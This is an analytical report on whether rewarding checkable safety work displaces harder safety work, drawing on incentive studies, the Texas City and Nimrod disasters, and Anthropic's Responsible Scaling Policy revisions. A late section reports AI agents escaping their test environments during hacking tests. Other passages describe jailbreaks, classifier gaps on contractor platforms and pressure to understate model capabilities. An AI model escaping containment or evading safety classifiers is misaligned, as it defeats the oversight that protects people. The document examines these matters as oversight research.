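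Spare time is another possible explanation. Teachers in the Kenyan study were absent on a fifth of school days, and those who wanted the reward could prepare students for exams outside class. The factory workers on hourly wages also had effort to spare, since a letter alone made them noticeably faster, yet their quality suffered the most. The difference is probably that a Kenyan teacher could add a session and leave her lessons as they were, whereas a packer has to fold the instructions and check the label in the same few seconds. Spare time or effort prevents displacement only if people can use it without hurrying the rest of their work.

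The most likely explanation for the Indian results, and perhaps for the British ones, is that the tasks support each other. But such tasks did not always improve together. A medical group that sets up automatic reminders for cervical cancer tests could extend them to chlamydia tests at little cost. Mullen and colleagues expected groups to do this, but found that chlamydia screening fell. They conclude that even a small cost can deter a group when extending the reminders earns it nothing.

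The effect of a reward does not depend simply on its size. PacifiCare's first bonuses changed almost nothing, while the larger joint scheme increased cervical screening but may have displaced other work. In India, however, a bonus of 3 per cent of pay was enough to produce large gains in learning.

### Which of these conditions AI developers share

To the public, a frontier developer's hard-to-check work resembles the quality of the packing in the Chinese factories, because an outsider can rarely trace a missed danger to a particular decision not to look for it. Inside the company, conditions are closer to those of the journal referees. Colleagues and managers often know who did a piece of research and how carefully, so a researcher's reputation may give her a reason to do good work even when nobody rewards it directly. That reason is weaker when the managers themselves respond to outside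 rewards.

The nursing homes are the closest match in form. In both cases, the law requires an organisation to disclose part of what it does, and much of its reward comes from customers and reputation. Lu's finding on nonprofit homes is relevant because AI companies often say that safety is part of their mission, and a sincere mission did not stop these homes from moving towards the measures that outsiders could see. The effect may be weaker for AI developers because few customers choose a model by reading its safety report, so disclosure may bring developers less commercial reward than it brought the homes.

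The Kenyan and Indian schools are a poorer guide to AI safety work. Kenyan teachers did little creative teaching that could be lost, whereas AI researchers may do a good deal of unrewarded work that could be. It is also unclear whether checkable safety work helps other safety work as much as reading helps a child learn science. The experience with chlamydia tests gives some reason for caution about this. A company that builds good software for running legally required evaluations could use it to examine more unusual questions with modest extra effort, but it might not bother if nobody asked for the results.

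Once audits become regular, developers may behave like nursing homes and put their best people on the audited work only while auditors are present. Auditors could then overestimate how safe all the companies are and still rank them correctly. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* found that inspection ratings ranked nursing homes correctly. An annual audit of the past year's records is harder to prepare for in this way than a visit, provided that staff made the records at the time.

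The case of the piece-rate workers suggests how a study of displacement at AI companies could mislead. Several frontier developers published safety frameworks and evaluation results before any law required them to, partly for their reputation. A study comparing work before and after a new law might therefore find little change in hard-to-check work, because the earlier rewards had already drawn effort away from it. The study would show that the law did little extra harm, but it would not measure how much of this work developers had neglected before the law.

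In all of these studies, researchers could find displacement only in work that somebody could in principle have checked, by counting defects, setting another exam or reading medical records. The table therefore has no examples of work that even a determined researcher cannot measure. This limitation probably matters more in AI than in any of the original fields. Neglect could also do more harm in AI. A clock factory gained from 16 per cent more output despite a few extra faulty clocks, whereas a developer that finished 16 per cent more evaluations but overlooked one serious danger could be far worse off.

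## Has safety paperwork displaced safety in hazardous industries?

Most of the studies above looked at rewards for something other than safety, such as output or exam scores. Refineries and air forces have rewarded or audited safety work itself, which is closer to an AI developer's situation. After two disasters, at a Texas refinery in 2005 and on a British military aircraft in 2006, investigators found that the safety records had looked reassuring while a serious danger went unaddressed. It is harder to show that the effort spent on those records caused the neglect.

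### Texas City: a good injury rate in a decaying plant

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a unit after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

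The oil industry distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety is about preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is about preventing leaks, fires and explosions, mainly through design, inspection and maintenance. An injury rate is a fairly good measure of personal safety but a very poor measure of process safety, because explosions are too rare to affect it much.

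BP tied pay to personal safety but not to process safety. In 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus plan was the rate of recordable injuries, which by definition excludes deaths. That rate determined 10 per cent of the bonus, while cost measures determined 50 per cent. The performance contracts that affected managers' pay also covered deaths, days away from work and vehicle accidents. The refinery's process safety group tracked its own measures, such as the share of safety recommendations that staff had carried out, but these didn't affect anyone's pay.

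| Measure at Texas City | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | In the 2003–2004 bonus plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | – | – | "Best ever", managers reported in July | Yes |
| Process safety actions completed | 95% | – | 79% | No, removed in 2003 |
| Escapes of material from pipes and vessels | 399 | 493 | 607 | No |
| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 | No |

The second row is the most direct evidence of displacement. The refinery's process safety manager attributed the fall in the completion rate to its removal from the bonus formula. The multi-task model predicts such a fall when a principal stops rewarding one task and continues to reward another. But the evidence is two annual figures and one manager's explanation, and the refinery was also under heavy pressure to cut spending in 2003.

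The figures for escapes and inspections come from the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up on the Chemical Safety Board's recommendation, with former Secretary of State James Baker as chair. Overdue relief valve tests fell from 1,191 to 263 over the two years, but overdue tank inspections rose from 9 to 342 in the second year, so the inspection figures do not show a steady decline. The refinery had no 2002 figure for pressure vessels, so the totals are not fully comparable.

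Workers at the refinery described displacement more directly in a survey of its safety culture, which the manager commissioned from a consultancy, the Telos Group, in late 2004. They said managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophic accidents. The consultants reported that managers paid closer attention to individual safety because, like budgets, it "counted" for or against them while they held the post, and that poor maintenance was more acceptable because its consequences might come on "someone else's watch". The survey also found that staff thought the refinery rewarded production and budgets first.

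Programmes to prevent injuries also took up staff time. In 2004 nearly all employees received new training in safe behaviour and reported 48,000 observations of one another at work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that this programme typically did not examine process safety. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel concluded that head office had overloaded refinery staff with well-intentioned initiatives, and that this "may have undermined" process safety. This is how such initiatives can displace safety work, but the panel did not measure how many hours they took away from maintenance or inspection.

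### Other explanations for the neglect

Cost-cutting explains more of the decay than the injury bonus does. According to a 2002 BP review, capital spending at the refinery fell 84 per cent between 1992 and 2000, and total maintenance spending fell 41 per cent during the 1990s. BP took over the refinery only in 1999, when it merged with the previous owner, Amoco, so much of the decline came before BP's bonus plan. The cost-cutting looks more like the trade-off between performance and safety that Holmström saw behind BP's Gulf of Mexico spill than a conflict between two kinds of safety work.

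The neglected work was also not especially hard to check, but BP had left it out of its rewards. Anyone with access to the records could count overdue inspections, and the number at Texas City fell from 1,788 to 133 in the year of the explosion.

None of BP's five U.S. refineries had process safety targets in its performance contracts or bonus schemes, yet staff at Cherry Point, in Washington state, had a much more positive view of process safety than staff at Texas City. Cherry Point also reported almost no overdue inspections, but the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel doubted that figure after its consultants found several. Local history and management seem to have mattered as well as the reward, although the panel found significant weaknesses in process safety culture at all five refineries.

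### How the injury rate reassured BP's managers

The injury rate probably did more harm by reassuring BP's executives than by using up staff time. They had plenty of warnings about the Texas City refinery. A 2002 study raised serious concerns about a major accident there. In August 2004 the process safety manager told the plant's managers that Texas City accounted for over 90 per cent of BP's process safety losses in refining that year. Three people died at the refinery in 2004, and a business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that it would probably kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months.

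A BP vice-president for safety later said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held off because injury rates had improved. The head of BP's refining business also raised the site's bonus scores. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance might be the best ever.

BP already had reason to distrust injury rates. After three accidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, three BP engineers, including the process safety manager from Texas City, published an article explaining that figures such as days away from work were a poor guide to process safety. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, also relied on injury rates. It concentrated its inspections on sites where they were high, which left less attention for rare disasters.

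This harm differs from displacement because it would have occurred even if preventing injuries had taken no time from other work. A principal who sees one good number may stop asking about the rest of the work, and the agent then loses a reason to do it. This can look like displacement in the records, even though the rewarded work took no time from the neglected work.

### What the paperwork did at Texas City

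Staff at the refinery often completed forms without doing the work the forms recorded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that someone had ticked off the safety analysis for placing office trailers near the vent stack without analysing the hazard. Staff also ticked off start-up steps they had not carried out, and maintenance workers could close a repair order before the repair was finished. Telos called this a "check the box" mentality.

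BP's process safety audits of the refinery in 2001 and 2004 each lasted a week and mainly examined management systems, with little checking of what workers did. The auditors still found unresolved recommendations dating back to 1993, out-of-date procedures, and relief valves that had no safety calculations. Auditors had reported many of the faults that contributed to the explosion, but managers failed to correct them.

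Completing the paperwork for a safety review might have saved most of the victims. The refinery's rules required the review before a start-up, and senior managers had to sign that all nonessential people had left the unit and the neighbouring ones. Nobody carried out any step of it. All 15 people who died were contractors working in or near the trailers, and filling in the form honestly would have required moving them. In this case, the checkable work and the real safety work were nearly the same.

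### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for its use. It is meant to open the writer's judgment to inspection, because the writer has to name each hazard and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people, and its armed forces use them too.

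On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The British government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that escaped fuel had probably reached a hot air duct close to a fuel tank. Engineers had created the danger between 1969 and 1989 by adding first the duct and later the refuelling equipment.

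The Nimrod's safety case, produced between 2001 and 2005, should have caught this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, first identified the hazards, then assessed how well existing measures controlled them. Finally, a project team at the Ministry of Defence dealt with the hazards that remained. Another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser.

The process failed at each step. When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, including the risk of fire from the duct. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave its customer the misleading impression that the job was complete. QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports. The project team then judged the fire risk tolerable on a basis Haddon-Cave considered plainly inadequate. He thought those involved had assumed an aircraft with thirty years of service must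 be safe, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

The Nimrod safety case listed the fatal hazard, but the work of investigating it was unfinished, as any reader who counted the open entries could have seen. An independent adviser who had read the reports would have been well placed to object. The Nimrod example is therefore stronger evidence against sign-offs by people who have not read the file than against safety cases in general.

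The Nimrod case is weak evidence of displacement. Haddon-Cave did not show that the people who wrote the safety case would have found the fire risk if they had not been writing it. He also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganisation after 1998, which had shifted the ministry's attention from airworthiness towards financial targets. Those cuts could have caused both the poor safety case and the neglect of the aircraft. As at Texas City, though, the finished record gave people a reason to stop looking for hazards.

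Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having the people who operate the equipment help to write them, and calling them "risk cases". Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who also sat on the BP panel, argued in a 2011 paper that people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She preferred that analysts try to show how the system could be unsafe. This would help with hazards that a team is inclined to dismiss, but an outsider still couldn't confirm from the document alone that the list of hazards was complete.

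### Safety clutter

Paperwork can also absorb effort without any accident drawing attention to it. In a 2018 paper, Andrew Rae, David Provan and colleagues, safety researchers in Australia, introduced the term "safety clutter" for the build-up of procedures, documents, roles and activities that people perform in the name of safety but that do not make operational work safer. Clutter arises when two activities do the same job, a company applies a rule to work that doesn't need it, or a rule is more detailed than its purpose requires. They argue that it persists because adding a safety activity is much easier than removing one. Managers are more likely to be blamed for the next accident if they abolished a form than if they added one.

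In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), Rae and Provan separate two things that companies often treat as one. Safety work is activity meant to manage safety, such as training, audits and risk assessments. The safety of work is how well people are protected from harm while they work. Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds. Social safety work expresses a shared belief that safety matters, and demonstrated safety work shows outsiders that the company is safe. Administrative safety work sets and follows internal procedures. Physical safety work changes the workplace directly, for example by fitting a guard to a machine.

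Demonstrated safety work is close to what AI governance calls assurance. Rae and Provan argue that a company can do more and more of it for reasons that do not depend on whether anyone becomes safer. They do not claim that it is useless. A company may need it to keep a licence or a customer, and it can lead to physical changes. In 2017, Rae and Rob Alexander made a similar argument about "probative blindness", where safety activities raise people's confidence by more than the information they provide can justify. BP's injury rate is a good example of this.

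Both the clutter paper and the 2019 paper are mainly conceptual. They give recognisable accounts of how clutter forms, but do not estimate how many accidents it causes or how many a company would prevent by removing it. The definition is also difficult to apply, because calling an activity clutter requires knowing that it does not make work safer, and that is hard to know when accidents are rare. The Texas City start-up review might have looked like clutter on every day except the day of the accident. A company that cuts forms because nothing has gone wrong could remove useful ones too.

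A better test would be to remove selected paperwork at some sites, compare them with similar sites that kept it, and measure the hours saved and what staff did with them. The paperwork had been displacing safety work if workers spent the time inspecting equipment, but not if the company used the saving to reduce its staff.

### What accident inquiries cannot show

Inquiries start from a disaster, so they provide little evidence of how often the same conditions lead to no disaster. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel says that BP was not the only company to rely on injury rates. If many refineries did the same and few exploded, the practice may still have raised the risk, but an investigation of one explosion cannot show by how much. Warnings raise the same problem, because other large plants probably also have alarming memos in their files, written by people who turned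 out to be wrong or whose managers were lucky.

Hindsight adds to the problem. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who were told how an event had ended rated that outcome as more likely than people who were not told did. An investigator who knows that a tower overflowed will notice each ignored alarm and may underestimate how many other problems competed for the managers' attention. The 2002 study and the 2005 business plan offer some protection because they were written before the explosion, but the investigators chose which documents to quote after they knew the result.

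An investigation's method also shapes its findings. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board modelled its work on the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which looked for organisational causes behind the technical ones. Investigators who look for such causes in a large company will usually find some. The Baker panel was told not to repeat the search for the accident's root causes, so its report describes weaknesses at BP but does not establish which of them led to the explosion.

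A plant can be dangerous while its safety record is excellent, and one well-documented inquiry is enough to prove it. Inquiries are much weaker evidence that producing the record made the plant dangerous, because they include no similar plants that didn't produce such a record.

### Where documents and inspections reduced harm

Studies that include sites without accidents give a more favourable picture. A 2012 study in *Science* by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared Californian workplaces that the state's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection with similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. Because the choice was random, the study gives much better evidence of cause than an accident inquiry can. But an inspection combines checks of records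 with a visit, so the result does not show what the documents achieved alone.

Surgical checklists are a closer test of paperwork. Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied eight hospitals around the world before and after they introduced a World Health Organization checklist, which asks the surgical team to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and major complications from 11 to 7 per cent. The government of Ontario encouraged hospitals to use the checklist by making them report publicly how often they did. The hospitals reported almost complete compliance, but Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

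The two studies differ in more than the reward. The first had no comparison hospitals, and hospitals that volunteer for a trial may be unusually keen to improve. Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement. Still, the contrast is consistent with the idea that a checklist works by making a team talk, while a reporting duty rewards only the completed form. The Ontario study found no sign that the paperwork made patients less safe.

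All of these studies measured fairly common harms, such as workplace injuries and deaths after surgery, which researchers can count within a few years. The Texas City refinery had a good injury record when it exploded. The studies are therefore evidence that documented safety systems reduce common harms, but they don't show whether the same documents reduce the risk of a rare disaster.

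## Is there evidence of displacement inside AI companies?

The most direct testimony is a long post by Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic about how the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had affected its safety work. He published it in February 2026, on the same day Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version. He had begun advising on the policy about a year after Anthropic adopted it in 2023, and it had been his main job since January 2025.

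The old policy consisted of conditional promises. For example, if a model could help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place or pause. In May 2025 it activated the first demanding set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but it left the higher levels largely undefined. The rewarded work was reaching a level on time, because failing would have embarrassed the company and might have delayed its next model.

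### What Karnofsky says the old policy did

Karnofsky's remark that safety policies can divert staff from their top priorities is more a warning than a report of something that happened. He also says that the old policy distorted Anthropic's work on reducing and assessing risk every day. But he doesn't name any research project that stopped for lack of people, or say how many hours of staff time were diverted.

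Karnofsky is more specific about security. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic concentrated on a handful of measures against the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The most prominent was a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which slows down anyone copying very large files. Karnofsky thinks the limit was a reasonable bet, but he worries that the focus on weights led the company to underinvest in the many small, "unsexy" improvements that protect against all sorts of attacks.

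If he is right, one kind of security work displaced another. The displaced work was neglected because the policy did not require it, much as BP's bonus plan did not count overdue inspections at Texas City. It was not especially hard to check, since an outsider could have tested it by trying to break in.

Karnofsky also believes that Anthropic's models are much harder to jailbreak on chemical and biological weapons than they would have been without something like the policy. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to give help its developer has tried to block. Largely because of the policy, researchers gave priority to classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. The classifiers also needed work from people outside the safety teams, such as the engineers who run the products and the staff who deal with customers whose harmless requests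 the classifiers block. Some of the new effort therefore came from product work, which is the favourable case in the staffing example with 12 units. Karnofsky remains unsure that the result was worth the effort, and asks whether it is better to be very robust on a few subjects or fairly robust on many.

Karnofsky's last claim is that writing for outsiders helped the writers themselves. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wanted to explain to its board and the public why it believed it had met the standard. Karnofsky worked on the resulting report and found that putting all the information in one place helped the team see its biggest weaknesses. Later, when colleagues proposed exempting a customer from a classifier or changing how one worked, somebody would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. In this case a checkable document made judgment easier,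 at least for people who already understood the safeguards and wrote the document themselves. A compliance department writing it for them might have learned much less.

### Pressure on the verdict

Karnofsky describes another problem that is easy to mistake for displacement. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have needed protection against state-backed hackers if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He thinks the company could not have built that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. He felt enormous pressure on the company to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think it made any unreasonable decisions.

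Here, staff's conclusions about a model can be distorted without any of their time moving from one task to another, because one conclusion would harm their employer so much that they have a reason to prefer the other. More staff or longer deadlines would not remove that reason. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, lists this incentive among the company's justifications for the new version.

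The pressure matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Dropping the promise to pause probably weakened this pressure without ending it, since a company still has reasons to prefer a reassuring result. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons from AI that could significantly help an attacker to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company reported in August that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet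 the new threshold. Anthropic says the change better reflects the threat it is worried about. That may be true, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient for the company.

### Evaluations every three months

Anthropic reported a clearer case of displacement in October 2024, well before the argument over the third version of its policy. The original policy required a full round of evaluations at least every three months. Anthropic extended the interval to six months because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

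This is very close to the two-task model, because the date of a test is checkable and the effort to draw out a model's abilities mostly is not. In a review of its first year under the policy, published at the same time, Anthropic reported that its latest evaluations had finished three days late and that the delay let staff refine their methods and produce better results. Some evaluations had also left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts at a task and keeping the best one. Anthropic does not say that the deadline caused these omissions, though a team short of time might well make them.

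Anthropic was explaining why it had missed a date and relaxed a rule, so it had a reason to describe the date as harmful. It also did not say how much better the testing would have been without that date. But it identified the rule, the work that the rule rewarded and the work that suffered, which Karnofsky did not do in his remark about staff time. The case also shows that a remedy can be modest, because Anthropic kept the evaluations and lengthened the interval between them.

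In the same revision, Anthropic also replaced several specific rules for testers with general requirements. The original policy had, for example, required testers to use 1 per cent of a model's computing power to draw out its abilities. The revised policy requires them to match the effort that likely attackers would make. The new requirement is more relevant to safety, but its flexibility makes it much harder for an outsider to check.

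### How much weight the testimony can bear

Karnofsky had led the revision, which freed his employer, Anthropic, from an implied promise to stop training or releasing models if it could not keep their risks acceptable. A company that wanted to escape such a promise would have reason to say that the promise was harming safety.

Anthropic's official explanation also differs from his. It gave three main reasons for the new structure: the tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could easily meet the highest requirements alone. It did not mention staff losing time for more important safety work. Even if displacement was real, it therefore seems to have been at most a secondary reason for the revision.

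Karnofsky is more credible because he credits the old policy with gains that a simple case for abandoning it would leave out, takes responsibility for having emphasised model weight security himself, and says he has been pushing for the change since February 2025. Drake Thomas also thinks the original approach led to "misprioritization and bad outcomes", but he works for the same company and read drafts of the new policy, so he is not an independent witness.

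*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an April 2026 blog post by thezvi, presents the critics' case at length. Thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critics also say that a list of aspirations will motivate staff less than the threat of having to stop. Thezvi worries that Anthropic will now underinvest in precautions, and notes that Karnofsky's argument that a company may come to regret a binding commitment would excuse every company from making one.

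Karnofsky replies that he never regarded the policy as a promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving that impression. He doubts that the threat of a pause was the main reason the policy was effective. In his experience, people met goals because everybody knew that the leadership had publicly committed to them, and anyone who got in the way faced friction. He says missing a goal would still bring embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews. He compares the company to a runner who goes faster when trying for a personal best than when trying for a world record. He calls it an open question whether the new goals will be as powerful as the old commitments.

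This dispute is mostly about trust and how strictly a company should bind itself, and it does little to support or refute the claim of displacement. Habryka himself thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it.

Karnofsky and his critics could both be right about effort. In the staffing example, removing the reward doubles hard-to-check work from 2 units to 4, as Karnofsky would hope, but cuts total safety work from 6 units to 4, as his critics fear. Which effect matters more at Anthropic depends on where its staff went after February 2026, and the company has published only partial information about that.

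### What replaced the old rules

The third version keeps some firm commitments, such as maintaining protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and adds two kinds of public document. The first, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out high-priority goals in security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable, may change them, and grades its own progress. It also keeps an archive, *Previous goals* (2026), so readers can compare goals that have clear tests of success with goals that do not.

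| Goal | Test of success | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search for jailbreaks | Match or beat the hundreds of outsiders who search for rewards | Met nearly three months early |
| Plan for a highly isolated research network | Finish a list of components and a cost analysis by 15 May | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Data retention | Write an internal report by 1 April | Written on 29 March; no further goal followed |
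| Proposals for policymakers | Publish them by 1 July | Published by 8 July |
| Alignment with Claude's constitution | Keep the constitution public, assess models systematically, test the company's own arguments thoroughly | First two largely done; less testing than intended; goal retired |

The goal on jailbreaks had the clearest test. Anthropic compared its automated system with submissions from outsiders on 8 questions and 3 generations of classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. The goal on alignment was the vaguest, relying on words such as "thoroughly", and Anthropic concedes that staff did not test its alignment arguments as extensively as they had planned. Anthropic retired that goal while it considers which goals work best for alignment. None of the five goals in the current Roadmap is under the heading of alignment.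 The Roadmap's only remaining specific promise on alignment is to update the public constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, within 90 days of releasing a model trained on a newer one.

The theory would predict this pattern, in which the measurable goals were met and the vague one lapsed except for a deadline. But clear goals are easier to meet, or at least to declare met, even if they take no time from the others. Anthropic also still assesses its models' alignment and publishes the results. One part of the retired goal was worth dropping, because staff had checked a sample of training data for conflicts with the constitution and found nothing that existing reviews had missed. They stopped doing this check routinely, which fits the advice of researchers on safety clutter to remove checkable routines that add little.

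An entry from May 2026 gives better evidence that safety tasks compete for resources. Anthropic postponed the plan for an isolated network, one of its "moonshot" projects, because it judged that spending the same resources on a long list of ordinary security improvements would do more for safety. The tasks were clearly substitutes, at least for a few months. The decision may also have corrected the imbalance that worried Karnofsky, since it moved people towards security work that he thought the old policy had left understaffed. Whether it counts as harmful displacement depends on the value of the network and the improvements, which only Anthropic can estimate.

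Automation may reduce the competition for staff. The automated system found its jailbreaks in 24 to 48 hours, whereas outsiders had taken weeks to months. If AI systems take over much of the routine testing, it will require fewer people who could otherwise do open-ended work, although specialists still have to build the systems.

The second new document is the Risk Report. According to its introduction, the first Risk Report, from February 2026, covers what Anthropic's models can do, what protects against their misuse and how much catastrophic risk remains in several categories. Anthropic promises a new one every three to six months. The reports overlap with others that Anthropic has to write. Williams and Freund note that they appear broadly consistent with the quarterly summaries that California requires and with the reports under the European code. If staff can reuse the same analysis,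 each extra document takes little time. Anthropic also seems to have remembered the lesson of 2024 about rushed work, because in July 2026 it allowed each report to describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so that staff would not have to add last-minute changes.

Outsiders check little of this. A third party reviews once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, and under the policy this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A review of the reasoning in a Risk Report is required only if the report covers models above a very high threshold and its public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, demands one. The Next Web wrote in August that the Trust had not done so. Anthropic has run a pilot review on one of its four threat models, and Karnofsky says the company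 wants regular outside reviews as soon as possible.

### Evidence from other developers

Comparable testimony from other companies is scarce, and most of it describes commercial pressure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to staff and outside testers. When Jan Leike resigned as joint head of an OpenAI safety team in May 2024, he wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. SecureBio's four days with the Astra model in 2026 fit this pattern. None of these accounts cites reports or audits as a cause of the lost time. At a company under that much commercial pressure, stronger rewards for checkable safety work might draw effort mostly from product work.

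The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine developers in several areas, which allows a rough comparison across companies. All nine received a higher grade for sharing information, which is easy to check, than for existential safety, which covers preparation for the most extreme risks. Anthropic got a B+ and a D+, OpenAI a B− and a D+, and Meta a D+ and an F.

A gap between two grades cannot show displacement, because preparing for extreme risks may simply be harder than publishing documents. Comparing companies in the index doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the highest grades for sharing information and were the only companies to score above an F on existential safety, which is the opposite of what one might expect if publishing displaced the harder work. But companies that care more about safety, or have more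 money, probably do more of both. Raters also give credit only for work they can see, so a company that publishes more will look better at everything.

The Future of Life Institute also finds that even the leading companies are retreating from earlier commitments. If developers are weakening their frameworks while governments introduce reporting duties, a researcher who looked only at the timing could easily blame those duties for a decline that had other causes.

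### Did anyone outside check the controls that failed in 2026?

In many of the incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed in 2026, AI agents left their test environments during tests of hacking ability. In these tests, a developer asks a model to break into a practice target and relies on technical barriers to contain it. After these disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported the lower rating and that the change reflected uncertainty. Senior staff had argued on both sides.

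An outsider could check the barriers around a test by placing a harmless program inside the environment and seeing whether it can reach the internet. But Anthropic's policy did not require the company to allow this. The yearly outside review covers procedure, and the conditions that make a wider review compulsory had not arisen. State law had not led to such a check either, because no audit under the Illinois law had begun. Developers may have privately invited outsiders to inspect their test environments, but a company that neglected the barriers did not risk a bad audit for it.

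The theory predicts that companies will neglect controls nobody rewards, but a simple mistake can look the same. To show displacement, an investigator would need evidence that the engineers who would have checked the barriers were busy with something outsiders rewarded. Other explanations are at least as likely. The agents had become much better at finding ways out, developers were testing more of them, and somebody may simply have misconfigured a network. An account that covers only the incidents also has the same gap as the accident inquiries, because it leaves out the tests in which nothing went wrong.

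Another failure at Anthropic is more closely connected to the old policy, whose best-known achievement was the classifiers against biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, those classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and the logs, so nobody reviewing the logs could have noticed. Anthropic later had a model screen every message people had sent. Staff then read 62 of the conversations it flagged and 30 chosen at random from deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

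This could be a case of displacement, because the policy focused attention on jailbreaks through the company's products, where bounty hunters were looking for them, and nobody looked at the contractors. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. That is the kind of ordinary weakness that Karnofsky feared the company had neglected. But the people working on classifiers might have overlooked the contractors even without deadlines. An auditor who compared a list of where the models ran with a list of where the classifiers ran would have found the gap, so more checking might have prevented this failure.

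The episode also qualifies Karnofsky's claim that writing a report exposes weaknesses. Writing helped the ASL-3 team examine safeguards it already had in mind, but it did not lead Anthropic to consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its first Risk Report. Anthropic published that report in February, while the gap was open. To its credit, it corrected the report in its August one, raising its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low.

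### A test for displacement

A proper test would compare how each company divides its staff hours and computing power among product work, checkable safety work and hard-to-check safety work before and after a reward changes. The Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, could allow such a test. The theory predicts that the hard-to-check share will fall when the audits begin. If only the product share fell, or if new employees did all the audit work, the audits would have displaced little or no research.

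Research hours don't measure quality, since a team could keep the same hours but spend them on safer questions. To check for this, researchers could ask outside experts to rate internal memos from before and after the change without knowing their dates. The records should also start early, because companies will prepare well before the first audit, and a study that began in late 2027 would count that preparation as normal work. Claude already writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its main products, so staff hours account for less of the company's work each year, and researchers will have to rely more on data about computing power.

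The small number of companies is a bigger obstacle. Suppose six developers provided records and three of them were audited before the others. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even if audits had no effect, those three would show the three largest falls in research one time in 20. A one-in-20 chance is the strongest evidence the ranking could give, and it assumes that the order of the audits was random. With four companies, two of them audited first, the figure would be one in six.

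Illinois will not provide even that comparison, because its audits begin on the same date for every developer that is already large. Companies that qualify later will start later, but their staffing will also be changing for many other reasons as they grow. Smaller developers without audits make a poor comparison group for the same reason. A new model race or wave of departures in early 2028 would affect all the big companies at once, and a researcher could not separate its effects from those of the audits.

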